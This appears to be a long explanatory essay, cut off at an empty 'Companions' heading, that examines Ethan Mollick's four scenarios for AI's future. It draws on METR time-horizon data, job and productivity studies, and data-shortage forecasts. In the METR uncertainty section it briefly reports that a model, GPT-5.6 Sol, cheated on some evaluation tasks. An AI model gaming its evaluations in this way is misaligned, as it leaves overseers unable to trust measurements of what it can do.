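# Ethan Mollick's four scenarios for the future of AI in Co-Intelligence

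## The book, the four scenarios and how Mollick weighed them

Ethan Mollick is a professor of management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, where he teaches innovation and entrepreneurship. He also writes a popular newsletter on AI, *One Useful Thing*. In April 2024 he published *Co-Intelligence*, a guide to AI for general readers. In it he treats systems such as ChatGPT as imperfect partners for human thought and advises people on how to work, teach and learn with them. In Chapter 9, "AI as Our Future" (pages 193–210), he describes four scenarios: "As Good As It Gets", "Slow Growth", "Exponential Growth" and "The Machine God". A scenario here is a description of a possible future that people use for planning, and it need not include a date or a probability.

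In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), Mollick recalled that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model in the world at the time and the one he had in mind. People used it through a chat window, one exchange at a time. AI agents, which take a goal and carry out many steps towards it with little human help, still "felt distant", he wrote in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* (2026), a post about his second AI book. Even so, the last of the four rules he gave readers in 2024 was to assume that they were using the worst AI they would ever use, which presupposes that AI will keep improving.

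### Capability, diffusion and the jagged frontier

Capability is what an AI system can do. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by people and organisations, and it can lag capability by decades. Mollick considers AI a general purpose technology, meaning one that affects every industry. In a passage of *Co-Intelligence* quoted in one reader's highlights, he explains that such technologies usually spread slowly because they depend on many other technologies to work well. The internet, for example, began as ARPANET in the late 1960s and took nearly three decades to reach general use.

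Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Nobody knows anything' and 'this time is different'*, collected some bank estimates for Fortune that show how wide the gap between AI's capabilities and its economic effect can be. Bank of America estimated that AI could transform about 20% of workplace tasks, but that only 23% of those were cost-effective to automate at current prices, which leaves under 5% of all tasks. It put the actual gain in economy-wide productivity at 0.1% a year. So a scenario that specifies only what AI can do leaves most of the economic outcome open.

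Doubling time is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If the quantity grows by a fraction g each year, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. A quantity growing 10% a year doubles about every 7.3 years, and one growing 20% a year doubles about every 3.8 years.

The jagged frontier is Mollick's term for the uneven line between tasks AI does well and tasks of similar human difficulty that it does badly. Johnson (2025), in *Book review of "Co-Intelligence"*, quotes his example from pages 47–48, in which the AI writes a fine sonnet but cannot keep it to fifty words because it handles text in tokens (chunks of text) rather than words. Mollick and his colleagues found that management consultants did better work overall with AI, a result that held through 118 different analyses. But misjudging the frontier can lead to mistakes. On one task with a statistical trap and misleading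 data, consultants without AI found the right answer 84% of the time, compared with only 60–70% for those with AI. These figures come from *Co-Intelligence*, one reader's long notes on the book.

### The four scenarios

The details here come from those notes and from a second reader's, titled *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick. They are paraphrases, not Mollick's own sentences.

In "As Good As It Gets", AI stops improving because the technology hits a limit or regulators halt its development. Existing tools still help people at work, and convincing fake images reduce trust in what people see online.

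In "Slow Growth", training costs, regulation or technical limits slow AI's improvement to 10–20% a year. Work changes gradually, societies have time to write rules, and humans stay in control.

In "Exponential Growth", AI becomes hundreds of times more capable within a decade. Hacking, surveillance and the risk of engineered pathogens grow faster than policymakers can respond, and governments might have to consider shorter working weeks or a universal basic income.

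In "The Machine God", AI reaches and then passes human intelligence, and human dominance may end. The machines might solve humanity's problems or see humans as irrelevant.

The last scenario covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. The longer notes define AGI as AI that is as smart, capable, creative and flexible as a human. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in every area.

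### How likely he thought each one

Mollick thought the second and third scenarios were more likely than the first and fourth. In a webinar on the book, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, he said AI was unlikely either to stop improving or to become an existential threat, and asked people to concentrate on the two scenarios in between. He made the same judgment in print, in a passage quoted in the reader's notes *Living and working with AI* (2024). There he refers to "the more likely second and third scenarios" and describes them as a world where AI is everywhere but "very much in human control".

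Jain's reader review, *Co-intelligence*, records that Mollick called the static world the least likely of the four scenarios, and the second reader's notes add his remark that most people and organisations are nonetheless planning for it. He included the Machine God for a different reason, saying in the webinar that there are "enough serious people worried about it", so he evidently did not choose the scenarios by how likely they were.

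Together, these statements rank the two middle scenarios as most likely, in no particular order, followed by the Machine God and then the halt. If Mollick meant the order of the last two literally, he thought in 2024 that AI was more likely to overtake humanity than to stop improving, though he considered both improbable.

It is also unclear what he considered improbable. The webinar report and the second reader describe it as computers becoming sentient, while the longer notes describe it as AI surpassing human intelligence. A machine could do either without the other, and neither would by itself be a catastrophe, so we can infer little from a low probability of one about the probability of the other or of a catastrophe.

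Mollick puts no numbers on these judgements, though he does report other people's estimates. According to the longer notes, Chapter 2 of the book includes AI experts' estimate of a 12% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of living humans by 2100.

By May 2026 Mollick was stressing how little anyone knows. Lichtenberg reported him telling several hundred corporate leaders that "nobody knows anything", and that the only two questions that matter a lot are "how good and how fast". He then asked how long the exponential curve will continue and how sharply it will ease off.

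Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, interviewed Mollick that November. He agreed that people should worry about the apocalypse, but said he had a thousand other worries about things "already going to happen", such as the effect on jobs. He holds this view partly because he thinks dwelling on superintelligence leaves people unable to consider futures in which they still have choices. He is ranking worries by how much attention they deserve, which can differ from how likely they are, since an improbable disaster may deserve more thought than a minor problem that is likely.

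### Three speeds and a destination

Three of the four scenarios are rates of progress (none, slow and fast), while the fourth is a level that AI reaches. This is a defect because the scenarios can overlap, and fast progress may well lead to that level.

The overlap undermines the ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that capability fits on a single scale and that human-level AI requires a 100-fold improvement on GPT-4. AI that becomes hundreds of times more capable within a decade would then pass human level in that decade, so the third scenario would contain the fourth. If the requirement is 10,000-fold, the same growth rate would take 13 to 18 years to reach it. Even growth of 20% a year would produce a 100-fold improvement in about 25 years. Someone who considers "Exponential Growth" likely but not "The Machine God" must therefore assume either a short period or growth that ends below human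 level.

The scenarios also leave a gap between the second and third. Growth of 10–20% a year, as in the second, would make AI 2.6 to 6.2 times more capable in a decade. The third has AI becoming "hundreds of times" more capable in a decade. If that means 200 to 1,000 times, it requires growth of roughly 70–100% a year, or a doubling every 12 to 16 months. Growth of 40% a year would make AI about 29 times more capable in a decade, which fits neither scenario. Knowledge at Wharton and Jain both call the second scenario linear, but steady growth of 10% a year is also exponential, with a longer doubling time.

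The meaning of a figure like 10% also depends on what is measured. Test scores stop at 100%, so a model that already gets half the answers right cannot become hundreds of times better on that test. Time horizon has no such ceiling. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes with 50% success. The same year of progress could count as slow on the first measure and explosive on the second. A single figure is even harder to defend given Mollick's own idea of the jagged frontier, which is that AI's abilities are uneven across tasks. By his later account, AI went from terrible to superhuman at mathematics while remaining a poor long-form writer.

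Others have defined their scenarios more precisely. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, wrote four for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. Each describes a rate of progress to 2030, and the OECD's capability indicators supply the categories of what AI can do by then. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios on three trajectories, in which capability growth has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. Mollick attaches one set of social consequences to each speed, whereas the UK report treats adoption, job losses and international cooperation as separate uncertainties, so two of its futures can share a level of capability but differ in how widely AI is used.

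Nobody can score Mollick's four scenarios as forecasts, because they have no dates, units or probabilities. The 12% estimate in his second chapter can be scored because it names an event and a deadline. In *The Next Phase of AI*, Mollick (2026) opens an excerpt from his second AI book with a question whose answers can also be scored. He recounts that in 2022 some of the world's best forecasters had to name the year in which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

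### Scenarios as planning tools

The natural reply to the complaint about missing probabilities is that scenarios are for planning. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* says of its own scenarios that "They are not predictions" and that they help policymakers find a course of action that holds up under a range of future conditions. A school writing an AI policy can ask whether the policy would survive in each of Mollick's four worlds without knowing the odds. This reply seems largely right.

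It helps less with the missing dates and units. The school needs to know whether it is planning for 2027 or 2050, and how to tell which scenario it is in. The overlap between scenarios matters too, because a policy that copes with fast progress may fail completely once AI passes human ability. A planner who treats these as separate futures will not see that one can lead to the other.

Mollick also goes beyond the limits of the reply when he calls two scenarios "more likely" and steers readers towards them for that reason, which is a judgement of probability with or without a number. A planner would also weigh how bad each outcome could be, and so might spend a good deal of time on a scenario that Mollick sets aside as improbable. His May 2026 questions suggest a better list. A planner could vary the rate of growth ("how fast") and the level it reaches ("how good") independently, for example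 by considering rapid growth that soon levels off or slow growth that still ends above human ability.

### The reviewers

Most reviewers passed over the scenarios. The Wall Street Journal's *Learning to Live With AI* (2024) called the book "a solid explainer" and left them out. Sakar and Nayak's *Co-Intelligence and the Reconfiguration of Human Work and Learning* (2026) also left them out, and praised the book's emphasis on near-term consequences over speculation about AGI. Lim's *Book Review. Mollick, Ethan (2024). Co-intelligence* (2024) summarised the final chapter, including the possibility of a plateau and the danger of surveillance, without naming any of the four scenarios.

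The harshest review was by Ridley (2024), a librarian, who covered the list in a few lines in *Book review*, remarked that slow growth was "not the experience so far", and called the scenarios "very shallow and unhelpful". He instead referred readers in library and information science to a set of scenarios for 2035 from two research-library bodies, titled Democratizing AI, Technocratic AI, Divisive AI and Autonomous AI. Judging by the titles, those futures differ mainly in who holds power and how society divides, which Mollick's three speeds don't specify. "Unhelpful" seems too strong for a general reader who had assumed that AI would stay as it was in 2024, since the list at least presents three alternatives.

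Readers who considered which scenarios were likeliest disagreed. A page of reading notes from February 2025, also titled *Co-Intelligence*, rated slow growth and exponential growth the likeliest, as Mollick did. Jain expected the third or fourth scenario, though he admitted that he could not fully picture the fourth.

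## "As Good As It Gets" and "Slow Growth": progress stops or slows

Mollick doubted that AI would stop improving, whether because of a technical limit, such as a shortage of good training text, or a government ban. In passages from page 195 that one reader highlighted, he calls a legal or regulatory stop "slightly more possible", presumably than a technical one, but argues that a global ban any time soon is "extremely unlikely" without international consensus. No such ban followed, and by Mollick's later figures AI's time horizon grew from four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours in April 2026. The first scenario has therefore not happened, although it has no date and a halt could still come.

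Mollick's best argument against a technical halt is in *Confronting impossible futures*, a 2024 post in his newsletter. His first academic paper was about Moore's Law, the pattern in which the density of computer chips doubles every two years or so. He concluded that the law described a process rather than a technology. Chipmakers were all aiming for the next doubling, so when one technique failed, another usually worked, and outsiders saw only the trend line. AI labs also share a goal, AGI, and have a great deal of money, so he expected them to keep improving their systems even if AGI proved out of reach. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that one obstacle will stop progress, but a weaker reason to expect the pace to hold, because a shared goal attracts effort but can't guarantee that a workable technique exists.

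### The forecast that text would run out

Language models learn by predicting words in huge amounts of text, so a shortage of text would remove one of the main ways to improve them. On page 13, Mollick cites an estimate that high-quality data, such as online books and academic articles, would run out by 2026. In *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, Palazzolo reported a forecast from Stanford's AI Index that this would probably happen sooner, apparently in 2024. In the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI expected developers to use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

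For a while, the data shortage seemed to have arrived. Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (November 2024) discussed a Bloomberg report of a lull in AI development and attributed the lull to diminishing returns from more data. It also relayed a claim that other methods might get past this "data wall".

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* lists several ways labs now get more training data. They rework good internet text, pay experts to demonstrate tasks, and build practice environments where an AI must reproduce a piece of human-built software. Alongside the 2026 estimate, Mollick had mentioned the related idea that AI might train on its own output, as chess programs do when they play against themselves.

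The estimate could therefore be about right on the supply of text and still be a poor guide to when AI stops improving. Forethought expects data to become a problem again above human level, because these methods all draw on human work and nobody has produced work of that quality. It thinks this will slow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, but not stop it. Even then, progress may be much faster than anything in Mollick's second scenario.

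### Planning for a standstill

Mollick bases his complaint that organisations plan for a world where AI stays as it is on conversations with people in industry, academia and government. He writes in *Confronting impossible futures* that their plans often stretch a decade or more, yet very few allow for better AI. He partly blames the public debate, because if people think they must plan for either superintelligence or nothing, "nothing always wins". Many also don't know what AI can already do. Most had used only older models, and even in large audiences fewer than a handful of people had spent the roughly ten hours he thinks it takes to learn what current ones can do. The jagged frontier makes this worse, since anyone who wants reassurance can find a task that AI does badly.

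This is plausible, but it is one well-travelled speaker's impression, not a survey. An organisation with no plan for better AI may also expect progress to continue and intend to buy better tools when they appear, which is reasonable if it would lose little by adopting them late. Mollick thinks it would lose a lot. On page 196 he warns that pretending AI is like earlier technologies, whose effects took decades, would greatly reduce its benefits.

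He also thinks a halt would change less than people assume. Businesses had barely begun to fit AI into their work in 2024, so he expected existing systems alone to cause years of disruption.

### Fake content and shared facts

The same reasoning applies to information. The tools of 2024 could already produce convincing text, pictures and voices at very little cost, while checking them still took human time. Mollick therefore predicted on page 196 that the online information environment would become "completely unmanageable" and that the already fragile consensus about facts would quickly fall apart. He considered a return to traditional, edited media and the use of AI filters to sort the real from the fake, but he thought the filters unlikely to work because AI is bad at recognising AI content. He thought it much more likely that people would divide further into tribes, each believing whatever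 it wanted.

The volume of AI content has risen. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran a detector over 65,000 English-language web articles for *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025). It estimated that AI was writing about half of new articles by November 2024, after which the share levelled off. These articles rarely appeared in Google's results, so readers probably saw far fewer of them than the total suggests. The estimate also depends on the detector's accuracy, and Mollick says on page 163 that nobody can reliably detect AI writing.

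Trust in news has changed much less. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey covering 48 countries and territories, found that 40% of people trusted most news most of the time, the same as in the two previous years. That counts against a quick collapse, but it is weaker evidence against the tribes, because groups that trust different news could still produce a steady average. In the same survey, 58% worried about telling true from false news online, so the unease Mollick described is real.

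### How slow is "Slow Growth"?

The figure of 10–20% a year for "Slow Growth" comes from readers' accounts of the book. It is very probably Mollick's own, since it appears in the longer notes, the second reader's notes and Jain's account.

They differ on the shape of the growth. The second reader describes exponential growth slowing to 10–20% a year, which is still exponential, with doubling times of about 7.3 years at 10% and 3.8 years at 20%. Jain calls the growth "linear", as does Mollick in *Confronting impossible futures*, where he lists "linear growth in capabilities" among his four futures. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. If that amount is 10% of the starting level, the first doubling takes 10 years and the second takes another 20.

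The table gives capability as a multiple of its starting level.

| Years | Linear, 10% | Compound, 10% | Linear, 20% | Compound, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 38 |

Over five years, the difference between linear and compound growth of 10% a year hardly matters, and nobody could measure AI's capability precisely enough to tell them apart. Over twenty years, the difference is huge. Mollick probably meant "linear" loosely, as the opposite of explosive. That is fine for a general reader, but for a school or pension fund, the scenario covers two very different futures.

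On either reading, Mollick was imagining a sharp slowdown. In the book's introduction, he writes that models were growing in size by a factor of ten or more each year, which means doubling in under four months, although size isn't the same as capability. He added that progress would probably slow, but in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton at the end of 2025, he described AI as still advancing without slowing.

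His reasons for expecting a slowdown are largely the same as his reasons for expecting a halt. The two sets of notes list them as the cost of training, regulation, the scarcity of good text, and technical limits of language models like those argued for by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The same developments therefore tend to make both scenarios more or less likely. For example, both became less likely when labs found ways around the shortage of text.

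### Scams, and a science slowed by its own volume

Mollick's slow-growth world is still unsafe. On page 200 he imagines phone calls in the voices of loved ones asking for bail money. Malwarebytes describes a nearly identical real case in *'Car crash victim' calls mother for help and $15K bail money*. Fraudsters apparently copied a daughter's voice from social media videos and asked her mother for $15,000. A few seconds of recording are enough to copy a voice convincingly, and people can no longer reliably tell the copy from the original. The News-Gazette reported that a couple in Lexington lost $16,000 to a caller who claimed their daughter needed bail. Police were investigating this and two other phone scams, and at least one of the three used simulated voices.

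We can infer little from these cases about which scenario we are in, because the tools already existed and the scams would occur in all four. The second scenario differs from the others by giving people time to respond. The longer notes mention rules for using AI and systems for verifying identity. Malwarebytes recommends that families agree on a password in person.

The most hopeful part of the scenario concerns science. On page 201 Mollick cites a "depressing" paper which found that the pace of invention was dropping in every field, from agriculture to cancer research. The second reader records that the pace halves every 13 years. Both details match *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, except that they measured research productivity, the progress that a given amount of research effort yields, rather than the pace of invention. They found that research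 productivity halves every 13 years. Countries have kept growing by hiring more researchers.

Mollick attributes this to the burden of knowledge. Scientists now have so much to learn that they take longer to start contributing, and half of all pioneering contributions come after the age of forty. Researchers in crowded fields also cite new work less and keep returning to the same famous papers. AI could help by reading more than any person can and by identifying promising directions, which researchers have already shown it can do using past papers.

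Quite modest AI might be enough to offset the decline in research productivity. A halving every 13 years is a fall of about 5% a year, so tools would need to make each unit of research effort 5.5% more productive every year. But reading and choosing ideas are only part of research. Mollick later gave the example of drug discovery, quoted on Winsome Marketing's blog. If AI produced good drug ideas ten times faster, the rate of approval would become the limit, since trials still need patients and regulators still need people to review the results.

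### Jobs and output

According to the second reader's notes, Mollick predicted that in a slow-growth world tasks would change more than jobs and AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. He was still making similar points in November 2026, when he told Mills that "jobs tend to evolve" and that most chief executives he meets don't want to fire their staff and replace them with AI.

AI's improvement has not slowed to 10–20% a year, so recent experience can show how jobs fare when AI improves quickly but can't test the prediction directly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave examples in a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). A decade ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that radiologists would almost disappear within five years. Radiologists have since adopted AI enthusiastically, and their numbers have grown. Machine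 translation came close to human quality nearly ten years ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. Narayanan says one reason is that demand for a task grows when it gets faster and cheaper.

These examples fit the idea that tasks change more than jobs, but a few occupations can't show whether AI creates more jobs than it destroys. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum survey of over 1,000 employers, which projected that 92 million roles would disappear by 2030 and 170 million new ones would appear. That agrees with Mollick, but it is only a projection. Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are a poor guide too. In every case Narayanan and his colleagues examined, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI. Layoffs can also understate AI's effect, because they don't include jobs lost when companies stop hiring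 beginners.

The prediction looks weakest for beginners. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* also reports an analysis by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell 16% between 2022 and 2025, while employment of experienced workers held steady. AI may not be the only cause, but Mollick warned in the book that experts would give beginners' work to AI and so cut off the supply of future experts, and one would expect this pattern if he was right. The pattern is the reverse of his historical example, in which the most experienced telephone operators lost the most when their work was automated.

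Programmers, who adopted AI agents early, show how a large gain on one task can become a much smaller one overall. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, and then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI made that third ten times as fast and left the rest unchanged, a project would take about 70% as long, allowing roughly 43% more projects in the same time. Even instant coding would allow only 50% more. Narayanan thinks the other two-thirds may be growing as coding gets quicker, which would reduce the gain further.

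Charles Jones, who co-wrote the paper on falling research productivity, expects AI to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). He expects this even though he accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly. Software, where AI has advanced furthest, is only about 2% of the economy.

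Forecasts for the rest of the decade depend heavily on how much work AI takes over. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, modelled three paths to 2030. In the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows 15% a year.

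### Slow diffusion is a different scenario

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest explanation of why social change can be slow even when technical progress is rapid. They argue that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades because inventing methods, building products from them and getting people to adopt those products happen at different speeds. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

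The last stage, when organisations rebuild themselves around a technology, is the slowest. Narayanan gives the example of factory owners, who first swapped their steam engines for electric generators and kept everything else as it was, which didn't work well. The gains came when they realised that electricity could deliver power wherever they needed it, and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. That took about 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers, as well as new labour laws. He thinks this stage has barely begun for AI, even in software.

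Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts much of what Mollick put in "Slow Growth", including gradual change at work and human control. But Mollick's scenario assumes that AI improves slowly, whereas their argument applies even if it improves very fast. None of Mollick's four scenarios describes a future in which AI improves quickly but is adopted slowly. O'Reilly's *Scenario planning for AI and the jobless future* allows for that future by treating the growth of AI's ability to replace human work and the speed of its adoption as two separate axes.

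One of Narayanan's findings does support "Slow Growth". His team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes whether an AI that succeeds at a task will succeed at it again. An AI with 70% accuracy might always complete the same 70% of tasks, which makes it useful for those, or it might fail unpredictably on any task, which makes it hard to leave unsupervised. Someone who mainly wants to leave AI unsupervised could fairly say that the capability they need has been growing slowly.

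Mollick expects AI, like electricity and the internet, to take decades to realise its potential, yet he also warns against planning as if its effects will take decades. These views are compatible if some uses spread much faster than others, as scams clearly do. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on AI, while a fraudster needs a phone and a few seconds of someone's voice. Slow adoption may therefore protect jobs for years, but still leave society less time to adapt to AI-enabled crime than Mollick expects in "Slow Growth".

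## "Exponential Growth": rapid progress continues

In Mollick's third scenario, AI keeps improving rapidly and is hundreds of times more capable within a decade. Two readers recorded most of the details, one in the page-numbered highlights of *Notebook for Co-Intelligence* and the other in notes on *Co-Intelligence*.

In this scenario, hackers use AI to break into systems, and governments use AI to catch them. On page 204 Mollick warns that this could lead to "AI-tocracy", in which constant surveillance gives both dictators and democracies more control over their citizens. AI companions become better company than other people, which might relieve loneliness but also isolate people in new ways. New kinds of business appear because AI can do in days what would otherwise take years.

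Eventually people have much less work to do, and governments may turn to shorter working weeks or a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Mollick admits on page 206 that the adjustment is hard to imagine and that working hours have fallen more slowly since 1980. But he thinks the change may be less painful than people expect. Nobody wants to return to working six days a week in a Victorian factory, and people may come to feel the same about five days in a cubicle.

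### Thirty months of progress

On 20 October 2026, the day *Co-Existence* came out and 30 months after *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick counted 180 models that were better than GPT-4 was at its release. Nineteen of them can run on a modern smartphone, and many have open weights, which means that anyone can use and modify them. The cost of AI usage per correct answer on the Google-Proof Q&A, a test whose questions regularly stump graduate students, had fallen 750-fold, from 30 cents to 0.04 cents.

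These figures rule out a standstill, but they are weaker evidence that capability is growing exponentially. The number of models would rise even if each new one beat GPT-4 only narrowly, and prices can fall without answers getting better. In *The Shape of the Thing*, a March 2026 post, Mollick graphed four hard tests and saw few signs of a slowdown until scores neared the maximum. The best models had already reached 94% on the Google-Proof Q&A, which left little room to measure further progress. Because test scores have this limit, the time horizon is his best evidence.

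### How METR measures the time horizon

The figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times, so it uses experts' estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

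The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, which amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h divided by 4^(1/b). For an AI with a 50% horizon of 17 hours, that length is just over four hours if b is 1 and about one hour if b is 0.5.

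The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR says agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete.

### From four minutes to 17 hours

Mollick reports that the horizon rose from four minutes with GPT-4 to 17 hours in April 2026. That is a 255-fold increase, or almost exactly eight doublings. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 37 months earlier, so the horizon doubled about every 4.6 months.

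At 20% a year, the top of Mollick's "Slow Growth" range, the time horizon would have grown from four minutes to about seven in three years. His third scenario, "Exponential Growth", has AI improving "hundreds of times" in a decade, which requires growth of roughly 70–100% a year. At that rate the horizon would have reached about 20 to 34 minutes, still far less than the actual 17 hours. If the time horizon is the right measure, AI made most of a decade's worth of "Exponential Growth" progress in three years.

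Some specialists also expected less progress. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, made her predictions in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

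### Why the measure ran out

"And then the benchmark ran out," Mollick writes. To find the task length at which an AI fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the AI fails, and it had very few long ones. Its January 2026 test had 228 tasks, of which 31 took humans eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Only five took 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks are unreliable, so Mollick's 17-hour figure is just outside the reliable range.

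The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* shows how uncertain these measurements are. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In June, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

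The doubling time is much more certain than the horizon itself. A horizon of 8.5 hours would mean seven doublings since GPT-4 and one of 55 hours would mean nearly ten, so the doubling time would still be between 3.8 and 5.3 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion by allowing for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, but this bias remains untested.

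METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November, a month after Mollick's retrospective. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Exponential growth therefore continued beyond the range of the old test. But a working week is well short of the "17 weeks of work, or more" that Mollick says other studies suggest, and METR's figure seems safer to use.

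### What the doublings leave out

Mollick never said what would become hundreds of times greater, and *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody can. Saying that AI is improving exponentially requires a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI capability, and measures like the time horizon only track something related to it.

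In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. About three of the eight doublings in time horizon since GPT-4 fall in that easier range. The early progress may therefore look more impressive than it was, but the later doublings were harder and did not take noticeably longer.

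The tasks are also mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a 17-hour horizon in programming could have a horizon of minutes in another job.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than real work because they come with full instructions and a computer can check the result. METR compares them to work given to a new hire who knows nothing about the project. It has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations,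 and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The reliance on checkable tasks is a more serious objection than the choice of field, because training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer.

Finally, a model with a 50% chance of success is unreliable. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest. Estimates at higher reliability also depend heavily on the shape of the curve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. But the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so this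 objection applies more to estimates of what AI can do today than to estimates of how quickly it is improving.

### Whether the pace can last

AI companies have relied on rapidly growing computing power, and that growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The doubling time therefore rose from under five months to about nine. Some evidence suggests a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

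The amount of computing capacity that companies add each quarter is still growing, though more slowly, so total capacity is still rising fast. Companies are also concentrating capacity in larger data centres. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and larger sites allow companies to train more capable models.

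Money may be a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. Companies can borrow or sell shares to spend more, but only while investors expect a return.

So far, the slower growth in chips has not slowed growth in the time horizon, which suggests that better methods are making up the difference. AI may be supplying some of those methods. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI is doing some of the research. The chip figures cast doubt on whether a doubling every four months can continue for a decade, but much less doubt on Mollick's scenario, which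 needs a doubling only every 12 to 16 months.

### Hackers and surveillance

Some evidence supports the hacking part of the prediction. The Decoder reports that Palo Alto Networks has warned of autonomous AI attackers and thinks models like Mythos are fundamentally reshaping cybersecurity. The company sells security products, so it has an interest in such warnings, but METR's results also lend some support, since most of its tasks come from three fields, one of which is cybersecurity.

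However, those tasks are self-contained, while a company under attack can respond. Success on them is therefore weak evidence of how well attackers would do against defenders who also use AI, which is the situation Mollick imagined.

AI-tocracy is harder to test, because it depends on what governments choose to do and what their laws allow, but falling prices remove one obstacle. Suppose assessing a citizen's message costs as much as one correct answer on the Google-Proof Q&A. Assessing a billion messages would once have cost $300 million and would now cost $400,000, which almost any government could afford.

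### Companions

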